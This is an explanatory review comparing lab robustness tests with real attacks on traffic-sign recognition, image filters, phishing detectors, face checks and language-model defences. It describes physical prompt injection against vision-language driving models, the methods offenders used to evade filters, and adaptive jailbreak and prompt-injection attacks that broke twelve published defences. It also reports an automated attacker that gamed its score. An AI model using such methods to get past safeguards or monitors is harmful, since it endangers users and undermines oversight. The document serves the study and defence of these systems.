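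Two of the 30 combinations succeeded all three times, both against stop-sign recognition in the same car, and the other 28 failed every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% reported in the original papers for transfer between academic models. FTE had the highest published rate, 89.8%, and had fooled a commercial car in its own paper, but it failed in all ten of its combinations. RP2 had the lowest published rate, 18.9%, but produced one of the two successes.

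Three runs are too few to rule out a moderate success rate, since an attack that works half the time has a one-in-eight chance of failing three times in a row. The average also describes none of the cars, because two sticker designs worked every time on the vulnerable car and none worked on the other three. UC Irvine (2025), the researchers' university, announced that cheap attacks can make signs undetectable to some autonomous vehicles, which is accurate for one of the four cars.

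### Memory of signs already seen

Wang and colleagues suspect that the cars' memory explains much of the difference. They showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they passed its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work whenever the camera could store it, but an *appearing attack*, which makes the car detect a sign that isn't there, has to work only once.

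The usual score is an average over video frames, so it can't capture this. Suppose a pattern never works in the first half of the approach and always works in the second. Its score is 50%, but as a hiding attack it would always fail, and as an appearing attack it would always succeed. Wang and colleagues therefore propose two new measures:

$$\text{Hiding}=\prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)}\qquad\quad \text{Appearing}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-f_i)^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

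The approach to the sign is split into $n$ stretches, and $f_i$ is the share of frames in stretch $i$ in which the attack works. If the camera normally detects the sign at distance $d$, the car travels at speed $v$, and the car must view a sign for time $t$ to store it, then it has about $d/(vt)$ chances to do so. Suppose an attack works in half the frames at every distance and the car has five chances. The attack hides a real sign only if it works all five times, which happens 3% of the time ($0.5^5$), but it produces a false sign if it works at least once, which happens 97% of the time.

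The formula also suggests that the roof test was unusually hard for the attacker, because a slow car has more time to detect the sign. If a pattern hides a sign in 90% of frames at every distance, the detection distance is 30 metres and the storage time is one second, the attack would succeed on about 24% of passes at 5 mph and about 79% at 30 mph.

Wang and colleagues also printed the three hiding attacks for stop signs and measured them against six academic detectors. They averaged the new measure over ordinary driving speeds and a range of storage times:

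| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Average over frames, six detectors | New measure, same detectors | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 42.6% | 14.5% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 35.7% | 11.0% | 0 of 10 |

The new measure comes much closer to the success rate on the cars. It matters less for the ranking, because FTE came last even on the ordinary average once all three attacks were tested on the same six detectors. The original papers had put FTE far ahead, but each used its own target models. The ranking on the cars is uncertain anyway, since it rests on only two successes.

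The formula probably exaggerates the effect of memory because it treats each chance to store the sign as independent. The same sticker in the same light will tend to keep working or keep failing, and every combination on the roof gave the same result all three times. Memory also can't explain all of the attacks' failures. The one car that did not keep signs for 20 seconds resisted all six stop-sign designs, and the car that was fooled by two of them did keep signs that long.

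### Signs that aren't there

Model scores were also misleading about which kind of failure was more likely. SIB has a hiding version, which makes the system miss real signs, and an appearing version, which makes it detect false ones. In white-box tests, the hiding version looked about three times as effective as the appearing version when results were averaged over frames. On the new measures, the hiding version scores 45.1% and the appearing version 87.6%. A carmaker who relied on the average would have worked on missed signs first, even though false signs were the more likely problem.

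Later tests on cars support this. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Ma, Wang and colleagues, two of whom worked on the four-car study, used an image generator to make patterns that resemble advertisements or street art. They drove two commercial cars past the patterns, ten times for each scenario. On 97% of the passes, the car displayed a sign that wasn't there, either a 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing warning. Only 21% of the people they surveyed took such a pattern for a real sign. Earlier, *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera* (2021) had reported a false notification caused by a sign projected from a drone.

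A false sign on the dashboard doesn't necessarily change how a car drives. Ma and colleagues also tested their pattern on a simulated car that brakes for stop signs. It stopped the car in all ten runs, while three older patterns never did. The detector recognised the older patterns only at close range, too late to affect the car's decision. Counting one detection anywhere on the approach as a success would therefore overrate such patterns for an attacker who wants the car to brake.

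### Signs that language models read

Some experimental vehicles and robots decide what to do next using a *vision-language model*, which takes in pictures and text and answers in text. An attacker can write an instruction to the model on a sign, which is a physical form of prompt injection. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) put an obstacle in front of a small robotic vehicle, so that the right command was to stop. OpenAI's older model GPT-4o wrongly told the vehicle to go ahead in 4% of photographs without a sign, 88% with a printed sign on the obstacle, and 92.5% with the sign beside it. The model wrote that the vehicle could collide with something, but then cited the sign as evidence that going ahead was safe. InternVL, an open-weight model, was wrong in 17% of photographs without a sign, 54% with the sign on the obstacle, and 42% with the sign beside it.

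These scores, like the early ones for stop signs, are for single photographs. Burbano and colleagues did not test production cars, but for one task they also tested a whole system, a simulated drone choosing a roof to land on. A misleading sign worked on 73% of single images with GPT-4o, and it diverted the drone to a debris-covered roof in 92% of simulated flights. In this case, the single-image score predicted the whole system's result reasonably well and, if anything, was too low.

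Other simulations change the attacker as well as the system. *ReasonBreak* (2026) corrupts the text that a driving model receives. When testing the model alone, it searches for the most damaging corruption, but in simulated driving it uses one random corruption per model call. If the attack succeeds less often in simulated driving, the vehicle may be safer than its model, or the attack may be weaker.

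Defences that work for a robot may not suit a car. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, blocked every sign attack on a sorting robot by masking the text in its camera images. But a car needs the text on road signs. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), a driving model turned right because of a billboard that read "TURN RIGHT" and also drove past a genuine "Road Closed" sign. Masking would have prevented the first mistake but removed the warning in the second case.

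### Traffic cones in Denver

There seems to be no public record of anyone using an optimised sticker or poster against cars in traffic. That is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a missed stop sign would look like an ordinary error by the car or its driver.

People have interfered with driverless cars by simpler means. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* that a man in Denver pulls his car in front of Waymo's driverless taxis, places ordinary cones around them and throws eggs. He did this seven times in October 2026, which cost the company about $2,000 in total, and prosecutors have not charged him. The cone trick was already familiar in July 2023, when Schneier on Security published *Disabling Self-Driving Cars with a Traffic Cone*.

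The taxis recognise the cones correctly and stay put because Waymo programmed them to treat coned-off areas as closed. A taxi whose vision model had perfect robust accuracy would be just as easy to trap.

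## How offenders got past image filters, phishing detectors and face checks

Advertisers of illegal services, phishers and fraudsters have attacked deployed classifiers for years, and researchers and prosecutors have documented some of their methods. These attackers had money at stake and chose their own methods, which makes those methods a more direct check on a test than another laboratory attack.

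### Altered pictures on Chinese social media

Sellers of pornography, gambling and other banned products advertise on Chinese social media with explicit pictures that carry a contact address. The platforms forbid such pictures and screen for them automatically, so the sellers distort them enough to avoid detection. Viewers may notice the distortion, but the advertisement still works if they can recognise the picture and read the address.

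For *Stealthy Porn* (2019), Yuan, Tang and colleagues collected 4.04 million images from the forum Baidu Tieba and the microblogging site Sina Weibo between March and August 2018. Their program picked out images containing text or a QR code, located any people in them and checked each person separately for explicit content. It then ran the suspect images through filters from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, and kept those that at least one filter missed. This left 4,353 images, or about one in 930. On a hand-labelled sample, 91% of the images the program flagged were genuine cases, and it found 85% of the cases present.

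The sellers added noise to 49% of the pictures, covered part of 35%, rotated 25% and blurred 19%. A few changed colours, textures or transparency. They often combined methods, using at least three on 816 pictures. The largest campaign used 1,325 pictures, of which 1,238 were variants of a single image.

Yahoo's filter caught 39.7% of the altered pictures, Baidu's 35.5%, Google's 30.9% and Clarifai's 28.5%. All four missed 35.6% of the pictures. These rates make the filters look worse than they were, because the program had already discarded every picture that all four caught.

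A score for robustness to small changes would not have covered these pictures. In a follow-up experiment, Yuan and colleagues distorted 250 ordinary explicit pictures using five of the sellers' methods, at four strengths each. The weakest noise they added had a variance of 0.083. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, this noise changed a typical value by about 73 on the 255-point scale, nine times the standard limit of 8. Covering or rotating part of a picture changes some values by even more.

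A test scenario based on this offender would have done better. A tester who asked how a seller can alter a picture without losing the customer would probably have tried blur, noise and stickers fairly early. The follow-up experiment was in effect such a test, and simple distortions did make Google's and Yahoo's filters miss more pictures. But Yuan and colleagues chose the distortions after seeing the sellers' pictures, so the experiment doesn't show that a tester would have thought of all of them in advance.

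The sellers also disguised their contact details. A common open-source scanner could not read 595 of 1,430 QR codes, but the scanner in the messaging app WeChat, which customers were likely to use, could. Testing only how well a filter recognises nudity would not have revealed this second weakness.

### Phishing pages that confused a detector

A phishing page imitates a company's login page to steal passwords. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) studied a commercial detector that compares screenshots of web pages with the genuine sites. The detector uses several image classifiers for features such as logos and login forms. Phishers can't see its scores. At best they can subscribe to the product and wait to see whether their page appears on its blocklist.

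In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and sent 9,174 to human analysts because it was unsure about them. Two of the researchers looked through 4,600 of these, stopping once they had found 100 that might be deliberate attempts to confuse the detector. The other 4,500 were unlike anything in the detector's training data, for example because a company had a new logo.

The tricks on the 100 pages were crude. Phishers restyled the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped images on 20. They left out the company's name on 16 pages and the logo on 13. They also stretched logos, changed backgrounds and misspelled words such as "password". The counts for all the tricks add up to 147, which means many pages used more than one. Phishers have used some of these methods against text-recognition software for decades.

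Apruzzese and colleagues saw no sign that anyone had used a gradient, but they concede that only the phishers could confirm this. A worst-case test with a distance limit would exclude most of what these phishers did, such as deleting a logo, while a tester imitating a phisher could easily have thought of those changes. The detector more often had trouble with pages that were merely unfamiliar, a problem neither kind of test would have revealed.

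The researchers also obtained data from a 2021 contest whose entrants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they got past seven detectors but still looked the same. Four teams succeeded on all 70 combinations:

| Final place | Queries | What is known about the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Two people, finished on day 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | Not published |
| 3rd | 608 | One person, finished on day 12 |
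| 4th | 9,982 | Probably automated, with little human work |

The winners' attack used the fewest queries and the fourth team's used by far the most. The order may have been reversed for working time, although the winners spent part of the 42 days waiting to see what their rivals did. An attack budget stated only in queries can therefore be a poor measure of the effort an attack takes a criminal.

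Most offenders also face more than one classifier. Facebook's spam defence checks for automated activity, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for unusual behaviour, before it classifies the content of a post. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which check was responsible. Testing only the content classifier, whether against specific attackers or the general worst case, leaves out the three earlier checks.

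### A Chinese tax office's face check

From 2018, two people in Shanghai used other people's faces to register with a government tax platform, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*. They bought identity details and high-definition photographs on the black market and used an app to turn the photographs into videos of faces that blinked, nodded and opened their mouths. They fed the videos into the platform's face check through a modified phone, without using its camera. Once the platform accepted the videos, their shell company could issue false tax invoices to clients.

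A face check has to establish whether the face is the right one and whether a live person is in front of the camera. The fraudsters' videos did show the person whose name they had registered, so a face matcher that accepted the videos was working correctly, and perfect robust accuracy would have made no difference. The check for a live person, which relied on video from the fraudster's own phone, was the one that failed. A test scenario would have revealed this only if the testers had assumed that the fraudster controlled the phone, and iBeta's levels don't include that assumption.

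The fraud is one of the few crimes in ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American non-profit MITRE. Prompt Risk DB's copy of the entry, *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, divides the fraud into eight steps. Four are preparation, such as registering accounts and acquiring phones and software, and only one evades the AI model.

Prosecutors valued the false invoices at 500 million yuan, about $76 million, but MITRE (2023) reports losses of over $77 million, and AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, says the pair fraudulently collected that sum. The South China Morning Post reports that the group made "millions of yuan". Anyone who used the $77 million figure to check a forecast of such a fraud's profits could be wrong by a large factor.

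### What outsiders can reach

None of these offenders had the access a white-box test assumes. Surveys of people who build AI systems suggest this is normal. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) questioned 139 practitioners. Some had experienced attacks on their models, but they seemed more worried about ordinary security problems such as access control and botnets.

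The following year Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could do with their systems. In 4.1% of cases an outsider could both obtain the model and submit inputs, as a white-box attack requires. If the attacker doesn't need the model itself, the figure rises to 34.6%. The researchers also compared the number of queries that systems allow with the number that published black-box attacks need:

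| Queries an outsider may submit | Share of systems | Published attacks needing that many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | about 16% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | about 16% | – |

The remaining 19% gave no answer. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers are often too generous to the attacker and concentrate on query budgets that are rare in practice. The mismatch is less serious than it looks, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries is also possible where the limit is higher or absent, which by these answers is about 24% of systems. The survey measured only the opportunity to attack, and its percentages are approximate because the respondents volunteered.

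Researchers have also mostly studied systems that offenders are not known to attack. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63% used image data and only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. One in five included experiments on a real system.

### Whether a business needs a robust model

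Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies can do without one. They add costs to the break-even comparison of ordinary and robust models. The two are equally good when

$$c_n(1-p)(1-A)+c_a\,p \;=\; c_n(1-p)(1-A+z)+c_a\,p\,(1-A+z)$$

The left side is for the ordinary model and the right side is for the robust one. $A$ is the ordinary model's accuracy, $z$ is how much lower the robust model's accuracy is, and $p$ is the share of inputs that are attacks. The loss is $c_n$ from an ordinary error and $c_a$ from a successful attack. Every attack succeeds against the ordinary model, while the robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as it gets other inputs wrong.

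If both errors are equally harmful, the equation reduces to $z=pA$. With 95% accuracy and 1% of inputs being attacks, a robust model is worth having only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. In Bunzel's comparisons of similar image classifiers, the usual loss was about eight points, so the ordinary model is much the better choice. Robust training can also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, which the equation leaves out.

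The result depends heavily on assuming that a successful attack and an ordinary error cost the same. If the attack costs ten times as much, the same equation allows a loss of 8.7 points, and the choice becomes close. At a hundred times as much, it allows 48 points. Raff and colleagues accept that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for instance when a fraudster moves a loan abroad and an honest borrower would have repaid it.

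The offenders' methods are a stronger argument against robust models than the arithmetic is. The equation holds only if the robust model stops the attack, and a model trained against small pixel changes may not stop blurred logos or injected video, however expensive those attacks are.

Raff and colleagues recommend changing the system around the model instead. A company can require a payment card before anyone can query the model, retrain it regularly so that old attacks stop working, and have people check a random sample of its decisions. For the tax office, they suggest registration in person followed by a cryptographic key. These measures make a service less convenient, but the company doesn't have to predict which picture will fool the model.

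Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments, banks, companies whose models other firms build into their products, and software that attackers can examine on their own computers. Researchers who took apart the antivirus product Cylance found material that could be added to malicious files to make them look harmless. Raff and colleagues regard a robust model as one of the few workable remedies. The exceptions include tax offices, although a robust face matcher would not have stopped the fraud in Shanghai.

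### Attacks that leave no record

Recorded incidents may over-represent crude attacks, because people notice a blurred logo more easily than an invisible change. This objection applies particularly to the phishing study, because a well-computed attack would make the detector classify a page as harmless with high confidence, and the page would never have reached the analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues could therefore find only attacks that had partly succeeded. They also searched a database of more than 1,600 AI failures, where "evasion" produced two results and "adversarial machine learning" six, but the database can include only failures that someone noticed.

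Computed attacks work on commercial products. An early version of MITRE's catalogue, *Case Studies Page*, includes several, all by researchers or red teams. Two researchers got past the email filter Proofpoint by building a copy of it from scores the product revealed. Microsoft's red team fooled one of its new products with changes people couldn't see. Since the methods work, their absence from records of actual crimes means either that offenders don't need them or that nobody has caught the offenders who use them.

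The best evidence that offenders didn't need subtle attacks comes from Yuan and colleagues, who searched for such attacks directly and did not rely on reports. They looked among the altered pictures for any with almost invisible changes that got past all four filters, and found none. To check that their program could find such pictures, they created 200 with a standard gradient attack on Yahoo's filter. The filter missed all 200, and their program caught 196.

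However, by requiring pictures to pass all four filters, Yuan and colleagues could have excluded the subtle attacks they were looking for. A picture tuned to fool one filter often fails against another, so a seller who targeted only Baidu's filter might have produced a subtle picture that Google's filter caught. Their result makes widespread use of subtle attacks in 2018 unlikely but doesn't rule out their use by a few skilled sellers.

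The random audits that Raff and colleagues recommend would help settle the question for a particular system. An explicit picture is still explicit after an invisible change, so a correct human label will expose the filter's error, whatever method caused it. If an auditor checks 1,000 random decisions and finds no attacks, the true share of attacks is probably below 0.3%. Auditing the tax office's videos would have been less useful because they showed the right faces.

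### When the easy methods stop working

The other objection is that offenders use crude methods only while these work. Raff and colleagues themselves expect computed attacks to eventually become the easiest route if companies improve only their ordinary security. Yuan and colleagues found some evidence that enforcement changes behaviour. In a small sample of 80,000 Twitter images, they found six altered advertisements, a rate about 14 times lower than on the Chinese sites. They attribute the difference to China's stricter censorship, which gives sellers more reason to disguise their pictures. Even under that pressure, the sellers used noise and stickers rather than attacks computed from gradients.

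In December 2025, SecurityBrief's *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (2025) reported that iProov's red team had used face-swapping software and a virtual camera to pass identity checks on mobile phones in a test environment. The method was the same as in the Shanghai case seven years earlier, but the fake was better. iProov sells a competing product, so it has an interest in the finding, but courts have dealt with similar cases. OECD's *AI Deepfake Technology Used in Bank Fraud Scheme in China* (2026) describes a student in Changsha who bought face-forgery tools online and worked with organised fraudsters. The student used generated videos of moving faces to get past payment platforms' checks and helped steal more than 50,000 yuan.

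In these cases, better tools have made the old method cheaper and more convincing, and the offenders haven't needed to search for small pixel changes. The cases can't show what fraudsters will do once that method stops working, because it still works on many products. A European standard, CEN 18099, sets out tests against injected video, and InsiderPH's *New EU benchmark targets AI threats to KYC systems* (2025) reports that iProov is urging companies to buy from suppliers tested against it. If many do, later frauds should give better evidence on whether offenders turn to computed attacks.

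Offenders who did so would usually have to probe the system first, and its owner could watch for the probing. Eykholt and colleagues ran a black-box attack 100 times against an adversarially trained image classifier. Without monitoring, it always succeeded, after about 72 queries on average. A simple monitor that compared each query with the previous 50 detected the attack in 87 of the 100 runs. An attacker could avoid detection by mixing in enough ordinary pictures, but this took more queries and a correct guess of how many past queries the monitor compared. Such monitoring works only if the queries reach the owner. In the Shanghai case, as Eykholt and colleagues read the record, the check ran on the fraudsters' own phone and they could try as often as they liked.

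## Language-model defences that passed fixed tests and failed adaptive ones

Developers often test a language-model defence by running a fixed set of attacks against it, most of which worked on some earlier model, and counting how many succeed. By 2020, nearly all researchers who defend image classifiers had moved on to adaptive tests, but many who defend language models went back to fixed ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks. They wholly or substantially broke all twelve, most with success rates above 90%.

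### Requests, attacks and a judge

A jailbreak benchmark consists of a list of harmful requests, a set of attacks that rewrite them, and a judge that marks the model's answers. Much later work builds on two benchmarks from 2024. HarmBench, by Mazeika and colleagues, has 200 harmful requests, such as for help building weapons or writing phishing emails. JailbreakBench, by Chao and colleagues, has 100. Researchers also combine parts of the two, as in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026), which used JailbreakBench's requests with HarmBench's judge.

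The tester takes a request that the model should refuse and applies an attack to it, for example by disguising it as a programming task. The model answers the rewritten request. The judge, usually another language model, compares the answer with the original request and marks the attempt as a success or a failure.

Testers then turn the marks into a success rate in one of several ways. With $D$ goals and $N$ attempts at each, let $s_{d,n}$ be 1 if attempt $n$ at goal $d$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. Two common versions are

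$$\text{average}=\frac{1}{DN}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\sum_{n=1}^{N}s_{d,n}\qquad\qquad \text{any of }N=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\max_{n}\,s_{d,n}$$

The first rate is per attempt and the second is per goal. Researchers call both the attack success rate, and many don't say which one they used.

### One attempt against 392

Mixing the two versions can make one attack look much better than another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study that reported 89% success for its new attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for an established one. The new attack varied the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. It drew eight answers under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and kept the most promising, while the established attack drew only one answer per request. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least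 one of 392 works is 98% ($1-0.99^{392}$).

Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 unaltered requests from another study to a Llama 2 model, 50 times each, at a setting that made its answers very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original study had reached 88% on that model with a similar number of tries, and most had stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that repeated tries explained much of the jailbreaks' apparent effectiveness.

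Repetition doesn't always work this well. Luo and Han repeated JailbreakBench's plain requests up to 80 times each, at a less random setting, and succeeded on only 9% of them with Llama 2. The 83% figure is probably due partly to the extreme setting and partly to a list of requests that were often harmless.

Luo and Han avoid the counting problem by giving every attack of the same type the same number of queries. This makes attacks comparable, but a tester still has to choose the number. An attacker running a model on their own computer can easily make 392 attempts, while one using a monitored account might lose the account before making that many.

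### Judges that accept useless answers

Even a consistent count is misleading if the judge marks answers wrongly. Souly and colleagues showed with their 2024 benchmark, StrongREJECT, that many judges count any answer except a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless (reported in *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). A model that answers a question about explosives with a vague paragraph of school chemistry would raise the measured success rate, but the attacker would gain almost no capability. Judging usefulness is hard for people too, since non-experts may not know whether a set of instructions would work.

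The requests can be harmless. One of the 160 that Chouldechova and colleagues reused asks how adult content creators manage their online presence. The original study reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the category of political activities, which OpenAI prohibits. But Chouldechova and colleagues judge that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of that category's ten requests, with seven borderline and two clearly allowed.

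A judge can also make equally safe systems look different. Let $a$ be the true success rate, $h$ the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average,

$$\text{measured rate}=h\,a+f\,(1-a)$$

Suppose two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge marks 80% of answers correctly on each. If $h$ is 90% and $f$ is 30% on the first system, its measured rate is 60%. If $h$ is 76% and $f$ is 16% on the second, its measured rate is 46%. Something like this has happened with Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, because two judges often misclassified its unusual way of declining requests as compliance.

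*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey presented at a leading security conference, compared success rates measured by automated judges with those based on human labels. A language model that answered only yes or no was off by 11.66 percentage points, and Llama Guard, a model trained for the purpose, was off by 8.33. A panel of language models was off by 0.34 points but used 18 times as much text as Llama Guard.

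Rando and colleagues point out a further problem with testing defences that filter the model's answers. If the filter resembles the judge that scores the attacks, it will block the answers the judge would have marked as successes and let through the harmful ones the judge would have missed. The defence then gets a nearly perfect score whether or not it works.

### Twelve defences attacked again

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, picked defences that represent four approaches. Some add instructions to the prompt, such as a second copy of the user's request after any untrusted text. Others train the model on examples of attacks, and others put a separate filter in front of the model. The rest rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel, for instance, prompts a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming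 text, and treats the text as hostile if the model fails to repeat the word.

The original papers mostly reported attack success rates near zero. The MetaSecAlign paper reported 2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a simulated assistant handles emails, travel bookings and similar tasks. Nasr and colleagues ran AgentDojo's fixed attacks against two of the prompt-based defences and found success rates as low as 1%.

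The researchers' own attacks all repeat a cycle in which the attacker proposes a text, scores the result, keeps the best attempts and revises them. The *gradient* version resembles the attacks on image classifiers, but it is unreliable for language models because words, unlike pixel values, can't change by small amounts. The researchers used it on only one defence. In the *reinforcement learning* version, a language model writes an attack, sees the answer and a score, and tries again, five times per session. Training then adjusts the model to favour attacks that scored well. The model also received the part of each defence's paper that explains the method. The *search* version keeps a pool of attacks and asks a language model to vary the better ones, with up to 800 queries per task. Human volunteers supplied the fourth kind of attack.

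| Approach | Defence | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| Extra instructions | RPO | 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training on attacks | StruQ | 100% |
| Training on attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | 90% or more |
| Separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
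| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The rows come from different benchmarks and models, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Scoring errors are unlikely to explain the high attack success rates, because the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand. They had reason to check, because one of their automated attackers had learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times without defeating the defence. Ten of the twelve defences were also tested against prompt injection, where success is usually easy to judge, for example by checking whether the assistant sent an email.

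The twelve defences are not a representative sample. Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which the assistant settles its plan before reading any untrusted text, because the study's attacks were certain to fail against them in most of the chosen tasks. They note that such designs suit only some kinds of work. They also gave the attacker plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break.

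### Five hundred people and a search program

More than 500 people entered the human part of the study, a contest with $20,000 in prizes. They typed attacks into a web page and watched the assistant's reasoning and actions. At least one person succeeded on each of 29 combinations of task, model and defence that the search program also attacked. The program succeeded on 69% of them.

That comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could try each task while the program had one run. Only three participants attempted all 29 tasks. The best succeeded on 75%, and the program did better than the other two. Even so, the result shows that a defence can withstand a strong automated attack and still be broken by someone in a large enough group.

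Often only a small share of individual submissions succeeded. MELON reduced this share from 11.1% to 0.4% on a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts are independent, an attacker would need about six tries for an even chance of success without MELON and about 170 with it. The per-task score of 100% does not show this difference, which matters to an attacker who can send only a few emails before somebody notices.

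The contest's percentages are noisy. The share of successful submissions was higher with PromptGuard than without it for five of six models, in one case rising from 9.3% to 23.8%. A filter can hardly help an attacker, so the participants' skill and effort must have differed between the two versions of the task.

### What the fixed attack got right

Nasr and colleagues also published results for one fixed AgentDojo attack alongside those of the search program. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, they were as follows:

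| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |

The fixed attack gave a poor estimate of how often the defences fail. It never got past MELON, while the search program did on 89% of tasks. But it ranked the defences in roughly the right order. The two it never beat also did best against the search, and the defences that barely reduced its success rate barely reduced the search's either.

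The ranking of the defences is of limited use, because nearly all the adaptive attack success rates are too high for any of the defences to be trusted. PIGuard, the most resistant, also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the assistant completed from 74% to 39%. A fixed attack also can't be used to rank defences once it stops working. On OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack succeeded 0% of the time with or without a defence, while the search program's success rate ranged from 47% to 81%.

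### No distance limit for text

Image researchers could agree on what a worst-case test was because they had a limit on how much an attack could change the image, answers that were either right or wrong, and a gradient to guide the search for attacks. Rando and colleagues argue that language models have none of these, which makes robustness harder to define, achieve and evaluate.

An attacker may send a language model any text, so there is no natural equivalent of the 8/255 limit on pixel changes in image tests. If the model's weights are public, the attacker can also retrain it. Retraining an image classifier to make mistakes would be pointless as a test, but someone who wants weapon instructions may retrain a language model even if it becomes worse at everything else. Some requests produce harmful text without being useful attacks, such as asking the model to repeat a harmful passage that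 the user has just typed. Companies also change their models without announcing it, so another laboratory may be unable to repeat a test.

Programs produced the strongest attacks on image classifiers, but people have often produced the strongest attacks on language models. Without a stated limit, the "worst case" in a general evaluation of a language model is therefore the best attack anyone has tried so far, and the score depends on who tried to attack the model.

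Rando and colleagues consider several objections. One is that the field has merely moved from toy problems to real ones. Another is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a model never needs to give instructions for explosives, whereas an image classifier must still recognise cats. They reply that it remains hard to define what the model must never say, because an attacker can split a forbidden question into innocent-looking parts. A third objection is that newer models are plainly harder to attack. They reply that developers have reduced average failures far more than worst-case ones.

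They propose studying small, well-defined problems and keeping that work separate from demonstrations of real harm. Studying such problems would bring back something like the distance limit, which made image defences comparable but described few real attackers, as the road signs and phishing pages showed.

### Thirteen attacks on ten models

Xu and colleagues provide evidence on average and worst-case progress. They ran 13 published attacks, with HarmBench's 200 goals, against ten models released between 2023 and 2025. Here are four of the models:

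| Model | Average over 13 attacks | Most successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59.2% | 95.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.6% | 99.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23.2% | 79.5% |
| o1-mini | 16.8% | 68.5% |

Averaged across attacks, o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, was more than three times as robust as GPT-3.5. But an attacker can choose the best attack, which still succeeded against o1-mini on more than two-thirds of the goals. One method that succeeded 99% of the time against DeepSeek-V3 never worked on o1-mini, so a tester who used only that method would have judged o1-mini completely safe.

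Newer models were not automatically safer, since DeepSeek-V3 did slightly worse than the older GPT-3.5. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research non-profit FAR.AI, the speaker likewise attributes improved robustness more to developers' effort and investment than to models getting smarter. The speaker also says their team had still jailbroken every model it tried.

Benchmark scores might also improve because developers train on the benchmark, so Xu and colleagues trained two older models on HarmBench to check. The attacks' average success rate fell from 60.0% to 32.1%, compared with 19.8% for o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They conclude that exposure to the benchmark can't explain the newer models' advantage, but the training closed about 28 points of the 40-point gap, so exposure could explain much of it, though not all. The older models also improved by 26 points on a new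 set of goals, so they had evidently learned to refuse more widely and had not just memorised the list.

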